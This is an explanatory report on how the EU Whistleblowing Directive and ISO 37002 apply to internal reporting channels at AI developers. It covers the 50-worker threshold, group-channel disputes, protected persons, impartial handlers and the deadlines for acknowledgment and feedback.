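# Internal Reporting Channels at AI Developers under the EU Whistleblowing Directive and ISO 37002

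## What the Directive and the ISO standard are

An internal reporting channel is a route by which people who work for an organisation can report suspected misconduct to the organisation itself, in confidence. It may be a web form, a telephone line, a mailbox that one compliance officer reads, or a service that a contractor runs. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), or the Directive, is a law under which most employers with 50 or more workers in the EU must have an internal channel for reports about breaches of EU law. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 37002 in 2021 as a voluntary guideline on running a channel well, for organisations of any kind in any country.

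An internal reporting channel is meant to get information about wrongdoing early to someone who can act on it, without exposing the person who reports it. The European Commission's *Protection for whistleblowers* notes that people who work for an organisation, or deal with it through their work, are often the first to know when something is wrong there. *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), the text of the ISO guideline, adds that a large proportion of wrongdoing comes to an organisation's attention through such people. At a company that trains AI models, insiders can know far more than outsiders, because few people other than staff and contractors see a model's test results before release. The European Parliament's *Protecting whistle-blowers in the EU* describes how fear of reprisals can foster a culture of silence, since whistleblowers and even their colleagues and relatives can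 suffer for a report.

### The three routes for a report

Under the Directive, a whistleblower is a person who reports or publicly discloses information about breaches that they came across through work. Reports made through the internal channel go to the employer, and those made through the external channel go to a public authority that the member state has designated to receive them. Public disclosure means making the information public, for example in a newspaper or an online post.

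Under the Directive, governments must encourage people to report internally first when the employer can deal with the breach effectively and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation (any detriment at work that the report prompts, such as dismissal or demotion). But Article 10 lets whistleblowers go straight to a national authority, and those who report to a relevant EU institution or office get the same protection. An employer therefore cannot count on hearing of a breach first, especially if staff distrust its channel.

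Public disclosure has stricter conditions. The law protects a person who goes public after reporting to an authority, whether or not they first reported internally, if no appropriate action followed within the set time. It also protects a person who goes public without reporting first if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as when there is a risk of irreversible damage. The same protection applies if they have reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would be likely to bring retaliation or unlikely to get the breach dealt with, for instance because the authority is colluding with those responsible.

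### How a directive reaches an employer

The EU legislates mainly through regulations, which bind companies and individuals directly, and directives, which bind the governments of the 27 member states. Each state must pass or amend its own statutes to achieve what a directive requires, a step called transposition. The Directive's wording follows this pattern throughout. Article 8, for example, requires member states to ensure that companies set up channels, rather than ordering the companies to do so directly. An AI company in Munich therefore has duties under the German statute and one in Paris under the French statute, and the two statutes differ. If a national law falls short of the Directive, the Commission can bring proceedings against the state, but not against companies that followed the state's law.

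The Directive also sets only a minimum. Member states may give whistleblowers more protection and cover kinds of misconduct that the Directive leaves out, but they may not use its introduction as a reason to reduce existing protection. The national law of the country where the whistleblower works can therefore protect a report that the Directive does not cover.

### From LuxLeaks to 27 national laws

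The Directive followed a run of scandals. In 2014, the LuxLeaks documents, from the accounting firm PwC, revealed how Luxembourg had granted multinational companies very low tax bills. Luxembourg prosecuted two former PwC employees over the leak. When the Commission proposed the law in April 2018, it pointed to LuxLeaks, the Panama Papers (a leak about offshore companies), Dieselgate (Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests) and Cambridge Analytica (the harvesting of Facebook users' data for political campaigns). Its explanation, which EUbusiness reprinted, also named the Fipronil case, in which an insecticide had contaminated eggs. Until then, EU rules on whistleblowing covered only certain sectors, such as financial services and transport safety. Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, count only eight member states that already had a comprehensive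 national law.

The EU adopted the Directive on 23 October 2019, and it entered into force that December. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose it into national law, but they had until 17 December 2023 to require private employers with 50 to 249 workers to set up internal channels.

Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had adopted and notified complete measures to transpose the Directive by the first deadline, according to the European Commission's report on transposition, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024). In January 2022 the Commission opened proceedings against the other 24 member states, and in March 2023 it took six of them, including Germany and Poland, to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for financial sanctions. By June 2024 every member state had a law implementing the Directive.

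The European Commission found that all member states had transposed the Directive's main provisions, but it found errors in almost every area it examined in detail. Most states had made mistakes in the rules on internal procedures, such as the duty to follow up diligently or the time limit for acknowledging a report. Several required people to report internally first, or allowed them to report directly to an authority only in special circumstances, which the Directive does not permit. Several also left out parts of the definition of what a person may report, such as reasonable suspicions or breaches that have not happened but are very likely to. Leaving these out could matter a good deal to someone worried about a model still in testing. However, a large majority of states had extended their laws beyond the areas that the Directive covers.

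The Commission's review covered 24 of the 27 member states, as Nowers points out in *Conformity Check*. It compared the wording of national laws with the wording of the Directive, but did not examine how the laws worked in practice, because they were too new to have left much evidence. In *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), the EU Whistleblowing Monitor judged in April 2026 that no member state yet complied fully. It also reported that the Commission had still taken no enforcement action over the content of the laws, as opposed to their lateness. The Monitor is a campaigning project and applies a strict test, but the Commission's own findings are consistent with its judgement on compliance.

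A fuller evaluation is now in progress. The Directive called for one by 17 December 2025, and the Commission later promised it for 2026 at the latest. On 27 November 2026 experts from the member states met in Brussels and discussed preliminary findings from the study behind it, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, by Slovenia's anti-corruption commission, the Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije. The evaluation could lead to amendments. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions, reports in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that many of the people it consulted find the scope of protection too narrow. Nowers and Terracol fear that amendments would weaken the Directive. They expect business groups to ask, in the name of simplification, for the threshold for internal channels to rise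 from 50 workers to 250. They argue that the main problems are poor national laws and weak enforcement, which changing the Directive's text would not fix. The Commission has not proposed the higher threshold. If it were adopted, many smaller AI companies would no longer have to run an internal channel under EU law.

### ISO 37002

ISO is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, and its technical committees write its standards. ISO 37002 came from committee ISO/TC 309, which deals with the governance of organisations. CIR Magazine's *ISO publishes whistleblowing standard* notes that the British standards body, BSI, holds the committee's secretariat. BSI says it led the work.

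The guideline treats whistleblowing as a "management system", ISO's term for the connected policies, roles and processes through which an organisation pursues an objective. ISO divides the handling of a case into four steps: receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. The principles of trust, impartiality and protection apply to all four. *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems*, a white paper from PECB, a company that trains people in ISO standards, explains what these principles mean in practice. Trust depends on secure channels, trustworthy people managing the case and feedback to the whistleblower. Impartiality means dealing with conflicts of interest and treating a report the same way whatever the rank of the person who made it. Protection covers the whistleblower and others involved for as long as they need it, and includes support such as legal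 or emotional help.

ISO 37002 is not binding. Its clauses use the verb "should", and ISO did not write it for certification. By contrast, ISO 37001, on preventing bribery, and ISO 37301, on compliance with legal and other obligations, contain requirements, so an outside auditor can check an organisation against them and issue a certificate. A company can adopt ISO 37002 alongside either standard, but a certificate under ISO 37001 or ISO 37301 does not show that its whistleblowing channel follows ISO 37002. Following the guideline does not settle whether a company has obeyed the law either. ISO offers it as an aid to complying with whistleblowing legislation, but the Directive is older than the guideline, does not mention it and gives no credit for using it. The guideline adds detail that the Directive leaves out. For instance, the Directive requires an impartial person to follow up reports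 but largely leaves the employer to work out how to find one.

The 2021 edition of ISO 37002 is still current. ISO confirmed it on 30 July 2026, and the catalogue record lists no successor. No revision appears to be under way.

### The AI Act and the two questions for AI developers

Neither document mentions artificial intelligence. The EU's rules on AI are in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Commission's *AI Act* calls the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. As a regulation, it binds companies directly. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for others according to their risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and mitigate systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. The AI Office, a part of the Commission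 with more than 125 staff, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, it can evaluate a model, demand information from the provider and apply sanctions. The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the date the enforcement powers began.

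Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, to put the duties for general-purpose models into more practical terms. Signing it is voluntary, but unlike ISO 37002 it has official standing, because the European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, accepts adherence to it as a way of showing compliance with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

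The Directive has protected employees who report infringements of the AI Act from retaliation since 2 August 2026. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, published by eucrim, gives that date as the end of the interim period without this protection.

Two questions remain about AI developers in Europe. The first is what the general rules on channels require of a company whose parent is in California, whose evidence consists of model test results, and whose few experts on a given risk may all report to the same manager.

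The other question is whether the rules cover a risk concern, which is a worry that a model or practice could cause serious harm, whether or not it breaks a rule. Suppose a safety researcher believes that a model due for release next week could help someone build a biological weapon, and that the company's tests were too weak to reveal it, but no law required better tests. The Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of the rules without being plainly unlawful, and her concern may fall outside it. ISO's definition of wrongdoing includes lawful conduct that can cause harm, so a company that followed the guideline would consider her concern. But if the company fired her for speaking up, she could not rely on the guideline in court.

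## Which AI developers must have a channel, and who may use it

Whether the safety researcher in that example has an internal channel depends on which company employs her and how many people work there. The Directive applies the duty to each legal entity separately, so a multinational developer's German or Irish company, for example, is assessed on its own headcount rather than the whole group's.

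### The 50-worker threshold

Article 8 of the Directive requires private companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), this applies whatever the company's business, so an AI developer with 60 workers needs one. Article 8 does not specify how to count part-time staff, people who join mid-year or workers outside the EU, which leaves these points to national law. Ireland's *Protected Disclosures (Amendment) Act 2022*, for instance, counts "employees", which probably excludes freelancers.

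Companies of any size need a channel if they come under certain EU laws listed in the Directive's annex, mainly on financial services, money laundering, transport safety and the environment. A company that only trains language models will normally fall outside these laws, but an investment firm with 15 staff that uses an AI model to pick trades may well come under them.

Member states can also extend the duty to companies with fewer than 50 workers. A state must first assess the risk from the companies' activities, in particular to the environment and public health, and must send the Commission its reasons and criteria. The words "in particular" suggest that a state could also act on other dangers. Extending the duty could be useful for AI, because a team of 30 can build or modify a model that many people use. Staff of a small company without a channel can still report to the national authority.

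Companies with 50 to 249 workers must have a channel but may share resources for receiving and investigating reports, so two Paris start-ups of this size could share an investigator. Each company remains responsible for maintaining confidentiality, giving feedback to the whistleblower and dealing with the reported breach.

### The dispute over corporate groups

Many multinationals would rather run one channel at headquarters for the whole group. After inquiries from several large corporations, the European Commission set out its view in two statements, dated 2 and 29 June 2021 (Oppenhoff, 2021). In the second, a letter, it wrote that a company of this size needs its own channel even if it belongs to a group, and that the Directive "leaves no room for interpretation" on the point (European Commission, 2021). The group may also run a central channel, and the whistleblower can then choose between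 the two.

The companies had argued that colleagues can easily identify a whistleblower in a small subsidiary, that local managers may be involved in the wrongdoing, and that a central team is better at spotting patterns across countries. The Commission replied that the Directive already requires channels to be confidential, and that a whistleblower who distrusts local managers can turn to the parent company or an authority. Its research before the Directive also found that people failed to report partly because they did not know where or how. The case for a central team is stronger at an AI developer than at most companies, because the only staff able to judge a claim about a model's biological capabilities may work at headquarters.

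The Commission does allow headquarters a part in local cases. A subsidiary with 50 to 249 workers may use its parent's investigators if it meets these conditions:

- It keeps its own channel open.
- It tells whistleblowers that named people or a department at headquarters may see the report, and lets them insist on a purely local investigation.
- It gives the feedback and takes any other follow-up measures itself.

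The letter also covers problems that affect several companies in a group and that the subsidiary cannot solve. The local handler, who follows up the report, may then ask the whistleblower's permission to send it to the group company that can. A whistleblower who refuses can withdraw the report and go to an authority. Many serious concerns about a model would need this procedure, because a Dublin subsidiary can rarely retrain a model or stop its release.

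Germany reads the Directive differently. Its law, like the Directive, lets an employer entrust the channel to a third party. Under the official reasoning for the law, quoted in *Datenschutzkonforme Ausgestaltung von Hinweisgebersystemen in Konzernkonstellationen*, a parent or sister company is a third party because each company in a group is legally separate. One independent and confidential office can therefore serve several companies, including those with 250 or more workers, but each subsidiary remains responsible for correcting its own breaches.

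A weakness of the German reading is that it leaves little purpose for the 249-worker limit on sharing, at least within groups. The Directive lists outside platform providers, lawyers, auditors and staff representatives as examples of third parties. It does not list parent companies, though the list is not exhaustive.

Other countries also differ on whether companies in a group may share a channel. *Reporting channels*, a survey of national rules by the law firm Bird & Bird, says Denmark's original bill ruled out shared channels, but large Danish multinationals objected. The final law allows group-wide schemes but lets the justice minister withdraw that permission, in case it conflicts with the Directive. Estonia and Finland also allow them. Romania lets a company outsource its channel, but not to another company in its own group, according to the law firm Peterka & Partners.

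Later guidance has not ended the dispute. The European Commission's review of national laws, *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), criticised "a few" states for letting groups rely on a group-level channel alone, which it considered contrary to the aim of keeping channels accessible and close to the people who might use them. The national authorities that deal with whistleblowers disagree with one another. In a submission to the Commission's evaluation, their European network, NEIWA (2026), passed on one proposal for an explicit exception for business groups and another to confirm that a group channel can never replace the local one. It also noted that the Directive gives too little detail on sharing across borders.

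The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on group channels. The Commission's cases against Germany and four other states concerned their failure to transpose the Directive at all, according to a Court press release. For now, a developer can rely on its parent's channel in Germany but not in Romania. The safe course is to have a channel in every EU company with 50 or more workers, as well as a group channel.

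### The developers' companies in Europe

Google and Meta run much of their European business through Google Ireland Limited and Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, Dublin companies that each have far more than 250 workers. On the Commission's reading of the Directive, each needs its own channel and cannot share investigators with its US parent. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, where researchers work under British whistleblowing law because the UK has left the EU.

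OpenAI and Anthropic also serve European customers through Irish companies, OpenAI Ireland Limited and Anthropic Ireland, Limited, and have offices in Paris and Munich. If a separate company employs the staff in each city, each company's staff are counted separately, and a developer with thousands of staff worldwide could have several European subsidiaries below the threshold. Irish company accounts normally state average staff numbers, but they come out months after the year they cover, so the figures may be out of date for companies growing this fast.

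Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, has well over 50 workers. Its management is in Paris, so the people who can delay a release work close to the channel. Black Forest Labs, an image-model developer based in Freiburg, Germany, is much smaller and also has staff in San Francisco. Its German company could have fewer than 50 workers even if the whole business has more.

### A worked example: 45 staff in Dublin, then 60

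A US developer might have 3,000 staff, 45 of whom work for its Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary is below the threshold, so it doesn't need a channel unless it comes under one of the financial or other laws that remove the threshold. Its staff can report to an Irish authority and may also be able to use the parent's hotline. According to the Irish Law Reform Commission's Revised Acts, which print statutes as amended, a worker who reports to someone else under a procedure the employer has authorised counts as having reported to the employer. So if the subsidiary has told its staff to use the parent's hotline, a report to that hotline counts as a report to the subsidiary.

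Once the subsidiary grows to 60 employees, it must set up and run its own channel. Because it has fewer than 250 employees, the parent's investigators can still help if the Commission's conditions are met. Posting the California hotline number in the Dublin office is no longer enough.

Suppose an engineer in Dublin reports that headquarters left a dangerous test result out of the documents it prepared for the AI Office. The Dublin handler cannot correct those documents, so the handler asks the engineer for permission to send the report to California. If she agrees, the Irish company must still give her feedback. If she refuses, she can withdraw the report and go to an authority. She could also have reported directly to the parent, because Irish law allows a worker to report to another organisation about that organisation's own conduct. On the Commission's reading of the Directive, the subsidiary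 can no longer share investigators if it later reaches 250 workers.

The result might change if the US company had no Irish subsidiary and employed the 45 people directly through a branch. The legal entity would then have 3,000 workers, and Article 8 does not limit the count to workers in the EU. A literal reading of the article would require a channel from the start. A cautious company would set one up, since a channel costs little compared with a dispute over the count.

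### Who may use the channel and whom the Directive protects

The Directive protects many more people than a company must allow to use its channel. Under Article 8(2), the company must let its own workers report through the channel, and it may let most of the other people protected by Article 4 do so too. The table shows how the two articles apply to an AI developer.

| Person | Example | Must the channel be open to them? | Does the Directive protect them? |
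| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker, including part-time and fixed-term staff | Safety researcher on a one-year contract | Yes | Yes |
| Self-employed person | Freelancer who probes a model for dangerous answers | No, but the company may open it | Yes |
| Staff of a contractor or supplier | Data labeller at an outsourcing firm | No, but the company may open it | Yes |
| Shareholder, board member, volunteer or trainee | Non-executive director, unpaid intern | No, but the company may open it | Yes |
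| Former worker | Engineer who left last year | No, but the company may open it | Yes, for what they learned through the job |
| Job applicant | Candidate who hears in an interview about a skipped test | Article 8 does not mention them | Yes, for what they learned while applying |
| Member of the public | User who finds a flaw at home | No | No |

Members of the public are left out because the developer has no power over their livelihood. An academic who tests a chatbot from her own office is in the same position, unless she has a contract with the developer or another work-related tie to it.

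Protection also extends to facilitators (people who help with a report in confidence), to colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, and to companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. If the owner of a small model-testing firm reports a developer that is her client, the developer may not punish her by blacklisting the firm.

A company that opens its channel only to its own workers meets the Directive's minimum but may miss many useful reports. Outside testers and data labellers can see a model's failures before most employees do, and without access to the channel they would have to report them to an authority. The Directive's recitals encourage companies to open their channels to suppliers and others "to any extent possible", and Ireland has put this into its statute (Revised Acts).

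According to the European Commission, several states' laws left out some of the people listed in Article 4, such as trainees, volunteers, contractors or suppliers. A freelance tester should therefore check the national law before relying on the Directive. NEIWA also reports uncertainty over who counts as a shareholder or a volunteer. It is unclear, for example, whether the Directive covers someone whose only link to a listed developer is owning a few of its shares.

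### Staff outside the EU and reports about headquarters

Protection does not depend on nationality. An American who works for the Dublin subsidiary has the same rights as an Irish colleague. The harder case is a researcher who works in California for the US parent and learns that her employer is breaking EU law.

The Directive has no article on its territorial reach. It borrows its definition of a worker from the EU treaty's rules on free movement, which suggests that the job must have some real link to the EU. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, takes a firmer view in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). It holds that the protection covers people whose contracts come under EU law, and concludes that a California-based employee may send a report to the AI Office but gets no EU protection from retaliation.

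AIWI is probably right about the Californian, though the Directive contains no test based on contracts. Such a test could also mislead people who work in Europe. Under the EU's rules on which country's law governs a contract, a clause choosing Californian law cannot take away the mandatory protections of the country where someone habitually works. A researcher in Paris with such a clause should still be able to rely on French law.

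Some workers may be able to use a channel without being protected when they do. According to legalguide.ie's *Disclosure Channels*, a company in Ireland must make its channel accessible to the workers of its subsidiaries and affiliates. If "affiliates" includes the US parent, the researcher in California could report through the Dublin channel. But she might have no claim under Irish law if her American employer then fired her.

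The position is clearer for a worker in the EU who reports on conduct at headquarters. Article 5 of the Directive covers breaches in the organisation where the person works and in any other they deal with through work. An engineer in Dublin who works with colleagues in San Francisco can therefore report what the parent does there, if it is a breach the Directive covers. The parent's conduct can be such a breach because the AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Irish law also covers wrongdoing outside the country, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Ireland Summary Guide on Law for EU WB Monitor* (2024).

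The engineer's remedies are less certain if the parent, rather than her Irish employer, retaliates, for example by cancelling her share options in the US company. Cross-border remedies are a problem even within the EU. In its submission, NEIWA discusses whistleblowers who suffer retaliation in a member state other than the one where they live. It proposes that states recognise each other's decisions on who counts as a whistleblower, but this would not bind a parent company in California.

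## Taking in a report and choosing an impartial handler

A company that must run a channel has to decide how to receive reports and who will handle them. The Directive gives it wide freedom over both, but the handler must be impartial.

### Written reports, calls and meetings

Under Article 9(2), a channel must let people report in writing, orally or both. A company that takes oral reports must accept them by telephone or another voice messaging system. If a whistleblower asks to report in person, the company must arrange a meeting within a reasonable time. The recitals list post, a complaint box and an online platform as acceptable written routes, and let each company choose as long as it keeps the whistleblower's identity confidential. Public authorities, however, must accept both written and oral reports.

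The article mentions meetings in its sentence on oral reporting, so a company with only a web form might argue that it need not offer meetings. The recital suggests otherwise, since it attaches the right to a meeting to both written and oral channels. The European Commission lists the timeframe for meetings among the points that national laws got wrong. Some NEIWA authorities want to weaken the duty. They object to scheduling a meeting before they know anything about the report, and want to decide whether one is worthwhile. NEIWA members have also proposed making a web-based channel compulsory.

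Meetings could be especially useful at an AI developer. A complaint that a safety test was too weak may rest on hundreds of pages of logs, and a hotline operator working from a script won't know what to ask about them. The whistleblower may also hesitate to upload confidential test results to an outside firm's website. A written report followed by a meeting with someone who understands the logs would suit such evidence better than a hotline alone.

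Many people will first tell their manager or raise the problem in a team chat, rather than use the official channel. If a report reaches the wrong person at a public authority, the Directive requires that person to keep the identities secret and promptly forward the report, unaltered, to the staff who handle reports. It has no such rule for companies. NEIWA's members find it unclear whether an informal report to a manager counts as an internal report and so earns protection. Transparency International's *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2022), a set of best-practice principles, recommends that companies designate line managers as recipients of reports and train them for the role. As the law stands, a researcher who has raised a problem with her team lead would be wise to report it through the official channel too.

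### Anonymous reports

Article 6(2) of the Directive lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept and follow up anonymous reports. If someone reports anonymously and the employer later works out who it was, the Directive protects that person on the same conditions as any other whistleblower. The main condition is that they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the Directive covered it.

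About half of the national laws regulate anonymous reports, according to the European Commission. Most of these laws require either the authorities or every organisation with a channel to accept anonymous reports and follow them up. The Commission holds that a state which imposes this duty must treat anonymous reports like any others, but a few states have made exceptions, for example to the duty to give feedback. NEIWA describes practices ranging from a total ban to full acceptance, and recommends that the Directive make acceptance compulsory. According to one submission it collected, the Commission's position may make states less willing to allow anonymous reports, because these would bring the full set of procedural duties with them.

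ISO distinguishes anonymous reporting, in which the recipient never learns the whistleblower's name, from confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows the name but shares it only with those who need it. The guideline recommends neither accepting nor refusing anonymous reports. In EQS's *ISO 37002 whistleblowing standard*, an interview with two people who worked on the text, Andrew Samuels explains that national attitudes differ and that the drafters left the choice to organisations. Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the working group, adds that people will send anonymous reports even to a company that refuses them, and that it might be unwise to discard good information.

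At an AI developer, an anonymous report may still reveal who wrote it. If only five people have seen the results of a biological weapons test, a report that quotes those results could only have come from one of them. Anonymity also makes it harder for the handler to ask questions, which is nearly always necessary with a technical report. Unlike a letter, an online mailbox where both sides can write without the whistleblower giving a name solves most of that problem.

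### The handler under the Directive

Article 9(1)(c) requires a company to designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. The handler must stay in contact with the whistleblower, ask for more information where necessary and give feedback. The handler may be the same person or department that receives reports.

According to recital 56 of the Directive, the right choice of handler depends on how the company is organised, but the role should always ensure independence and the absence of conflicts of interest. In smaller companies, the handler may be someone with another job who is well placed to report directly to the head of the organisation, such as the chief compliance officer, the head of human resources, a legal or privacy officer, the chief financial officer or a member of the board. Courts use recitals to interpret a directive's articles, but a recital does not create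 a duty by itself.

Neither the article nor the recital contains a test of independence, so a company does not have to show, for instance, that the handler's pay is unaffected by a product launch or that the chief executive cannot dismiss her. NEIWA's members find the word "impartial" unclear, and NEIWA passes on a proposed definition under which handlers should have no close personal ties to the company's management and should step aside from any case in which they have a connection to the alleged breach or the people involved. One member also asks how a handler who reports directly to the head of the organisation can be independent. The question is fair because the Directive's examples are mostly senior managers who work for the chief executive.

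The Directive also has no explicit rule for reports about the chief executive or the handler. Handlers cannot investigate themselves impartially, so Article 9 must require someone else to take a report about the handler, but the company need not name a substitute in advance. Recital 62 gives the involvement of the person with ultimate responsibility, such as the chief executive, as an example of when a public authority would be better placed to act.

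PECB gives the example of Barclays, a British bank, whose chief executive was fined more than £600,000 in 2018 for using the bank's security team to try to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The whistleblower had accused him of recruiting people improperly.

The Directive does not require a company to train its handler, although it requires specific training for staff who handle reports at public authorities. NEIWA's members have proposed basic training for company handlers too. At present, an AI developer can comply with the Directive's text even if its handler has never seen a model evaluation.

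It is hard to measure how much these gaps matter in practice, but reviewers of all 27 national laws found that the reporting channels those laws require are often loosely structured and vulnerable to conflicts of interest. Government Accountability Project's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026) summarises their review.

### What ISO 37002 adds

ISO 37002 gives much more detailed advice on who should run a channel, but only its first three clauses are free to read. The most detailed free accounts of the rest come from companies that sell related services. Speeki's *Am I the right person to manage the whistleblowing programme?* quotes the text at some length, and a separate Speeki white paper covers the main clauses. Speeki sells assessments against the guideline, and it sometimes writes "requires" where the guideline has only "should".

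ISO calls the people who run the system the "whistleblowing management function". According to the passages that Speeki quotes, these people should have suitable competence, integrity, authority and independence, and "direct, unrestricted and confidential access to top management and the governing body". The governing body is whoever is ultimately accountable for the organisation, such as a board, a board committee or trustees. With this access, a handler can take a report about the chief executive to the governing body. The white paper adds that at least one reporting channel should be separate from the management hierarchy, and that a company should consider outside investigators if it cannot guarantee impartiality itself.

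Under clause 5.1.1, as Speeki summarises it, the governing body should set objectives for the system, approve the whistleblowing policy, ensure the system has enough resources, and review how it is working at planned intervals. Speeki finds that at most organisations none of this happens.

ISO also advises companies to assign different people to investigating a report and protecting the whistleblower, as far as they can. The two jobs can conflict. For example, an investigation might go faster if witnesses knew who had complained, but the person protecting the whistleblower wants to keep that from them. A company without a full-time handler may give the role to someone with other duties if this creates no conflict of interest or problem of trust or impartiality.

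Clause 5.3.3 covers delegated decisions. Speeki does not describe it, but ISO 37001, the anti-bribery standard, has a clause with the same title, which requires people who make certain risky decisions on top management's behalf to have suitable authority and no conflict of interest. Clause 5.3.3 probably applies the same idea to whistleblowing. If so, a chief executive should not let the head of product decide what happens to a report about a product launch.

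Under clause 7.2 of ISO 37002, a company should work out what its handlers need to know, make sure they know it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of this. The standard sets no minimum qualifications. Under clause 7.1, the company should consider resources such as investigators, legal expertise and specialised skills, which can be in-house or bought in. For an AI developer, those skills could reasonably include the ability to judge a model evaluation.

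Transparency International is stricter than both the Directive and ISO 37002. It recommends that the handler report directly to both the board and the head of the organisation, and that the company have a procedure for reports about the handler. In larger organisations the handler should preferably not be an executive or a board member, which would exclude several of the people listed in recital 56. Terracol (2022) writes in *Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, a shorter brief on the same principles, that the principles at least meet the Directive's standards and take account of ISO 37002. A developer that wants a stricter test of impartiality than the law provides could start with these principles.

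### Three designs for an AI developer

In the earlier example, a safety researcher thinks the biological weapons tests on a model due for release next week were too weak. A handler would have to find out whether staff ran the tests as the company described them, and whether those tests were good enough. A careful investigator with access to the logs can establish what staff ran, but judging the quality of the tests takes an expert, and every expert in the company may have worked on the release.

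A compliance or legal team is the obvious handler and fits the examples in recital 56. It knows the company, can get documents quickly and can speak to the people who control the release. But its lawyers may have approved the release or drafted the safety documents that the researcher is criticising. The head of the team usually answers to the chief executive and, at a fast-growing company, may hold shares whose value depends on successful launches. Few lawyers can judge a biological test, so they would probably ask the company's safety team, whose work the complaint is about.

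The company could instead pay an outside contractor, which must meet the same requirements under the Directive as an internal handler. Under recital 54, the contractor should offer appropriate guarantees of independence, confidentiality, data protection and secrecy. A contractor has no bonus that depends on the model, but wanting its contract renewed could still bias it toward the company. A law firm that advised on the release, or a testing firm that evaluated the model, would be judging its own work.

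Most hotline operators and law firms also lack the technical knowledge. Specialist testing firms have it, but they are few, and many depend on the same developers for business and model access. A contractor cannot postpone a release either, so it has to take its findings to someone inside the company. If that person is the executive who wants the launch, the conflict of interest remains.

A direct line to a board committee, or to a trust with powers over the board, bypasses the chief executive more reliably, but only if the chief executive is not a member and does not see the committee's messages. Directors can still have conflicts, because some represent investors who want the revenue and some may have voted for the release. Trustees who own no shares have less to gain, but they may depend on management for information and may have no power to stop a launch. Few directors or trustees can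 assess a biological test, so they would need their own adviser. They may also meet only every few weeks, too late to deal with a release planned for next week unless one member can act between meetings.

In a subsidiary, this route may be weaker than it looks. Under ISO's definition, every organisational entity has its own governing body, so for staff in Dublin that would be the board of the Irish company. If its directors are all executives of the American parent, a report to the board about those executives would still go to the people it concerns.

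For a report about a release, a contractor, an internal handler or a board committee would not work well alone. A sensible combination would have the contractor receive reports and the internal handler follow up on ordinary ones, with the board committee taking over when a senior executive is involved. The company could also appoint an outside technical expert in advance, with a confidentiality agreement and access to the test results, since finding one in the week before a launch would be difficult. The Directive allows all of this because different people can receive a report and handle it.

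The company would still need to decide who steps aside in which case. It could do so before the first report arrives, along the following lines.

| Subject of the report | Who should step aside | Who could take the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer or team lead | That person's own managers | The usual handler |
| The quality of a safety test | Anyone who designed, ran or approved the test | The usual handler, with an outside expert |
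| The handler or the legal team | The whole team | The contractor, answering to the board committee |
| The chief executive | Anyone whose pay or job the chief executive controls | Non-executive directors, with outside investigators |
| A release that the board approved | Directors who voted for it | Outside investigators, answering to directors or trustees who took no part |

If the company has no impartial handler for a report, the researcher would do better to go to an authority.

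### Handlers' own protection

A handler who tells the chief executive that a launch should wait may risk her own job. In its April 2026 submission, NEIWA reported that staff who handle internal reports lack specific protection, although they may face retaliation for working independently and impartially. A handler does not fit easily into any of the groups the Directive protects. She could claim to be a facilitator, but that term suggests someone who helps the whistleblower in confidence, and she acts for the employer.

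A handler's position is better if she reports the breach herself, for example to an authority, because she then becomes a whistleblower. But Government Accountability Project warns that loopholes in national laws particularly weaken the rights of people who report as part of their job. NEIWA's members have proposed extending legal protection from retaliation to handlers and penalising anyone who tries to influence their decisions.

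ISO 37002's advice covers handlers, because it defines detrimental conduct to include harm to anyone involved in a whistleblowing process. This advice gives a handler no claim in court, but her employment contract could. For example, a developer could agree that only the board committee may dismiss her, cut her pay or move her to another job.

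## Acknowledgment, follow-up and feedback deadlines

Under Article 9 of the EU Whistleblowing Directive, the company must acknowledge a report within seven days of receiving it and give the whistleblower feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. It must also follow up diligently, but the Directive sets no deadline for completing the follow-up.

### How the clock runs

An acknowledgment tells the whistleblower that the report has arrived. Article 9(1)(b) does not prescribe any other content, so an automatic email sent before anyone has read the report probably satisfies it. The deadline includes weekends because the article sets it in days rather than working days.

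Follow-up means any action to assess whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, to deal with the breach. The examples in Article 5 range from an internal enquiry to closing the procedure, so a handler who checks a claim, finds it mistaken and closes the case has followed up. Article 9(1)(d) requires follow-up to be "diligent", which the Directive does not define. A handler who never opened the test logs attached to a report would surely fail that requirement. It is less clear whether a diligent handler must consult an outside expert, or how soon.

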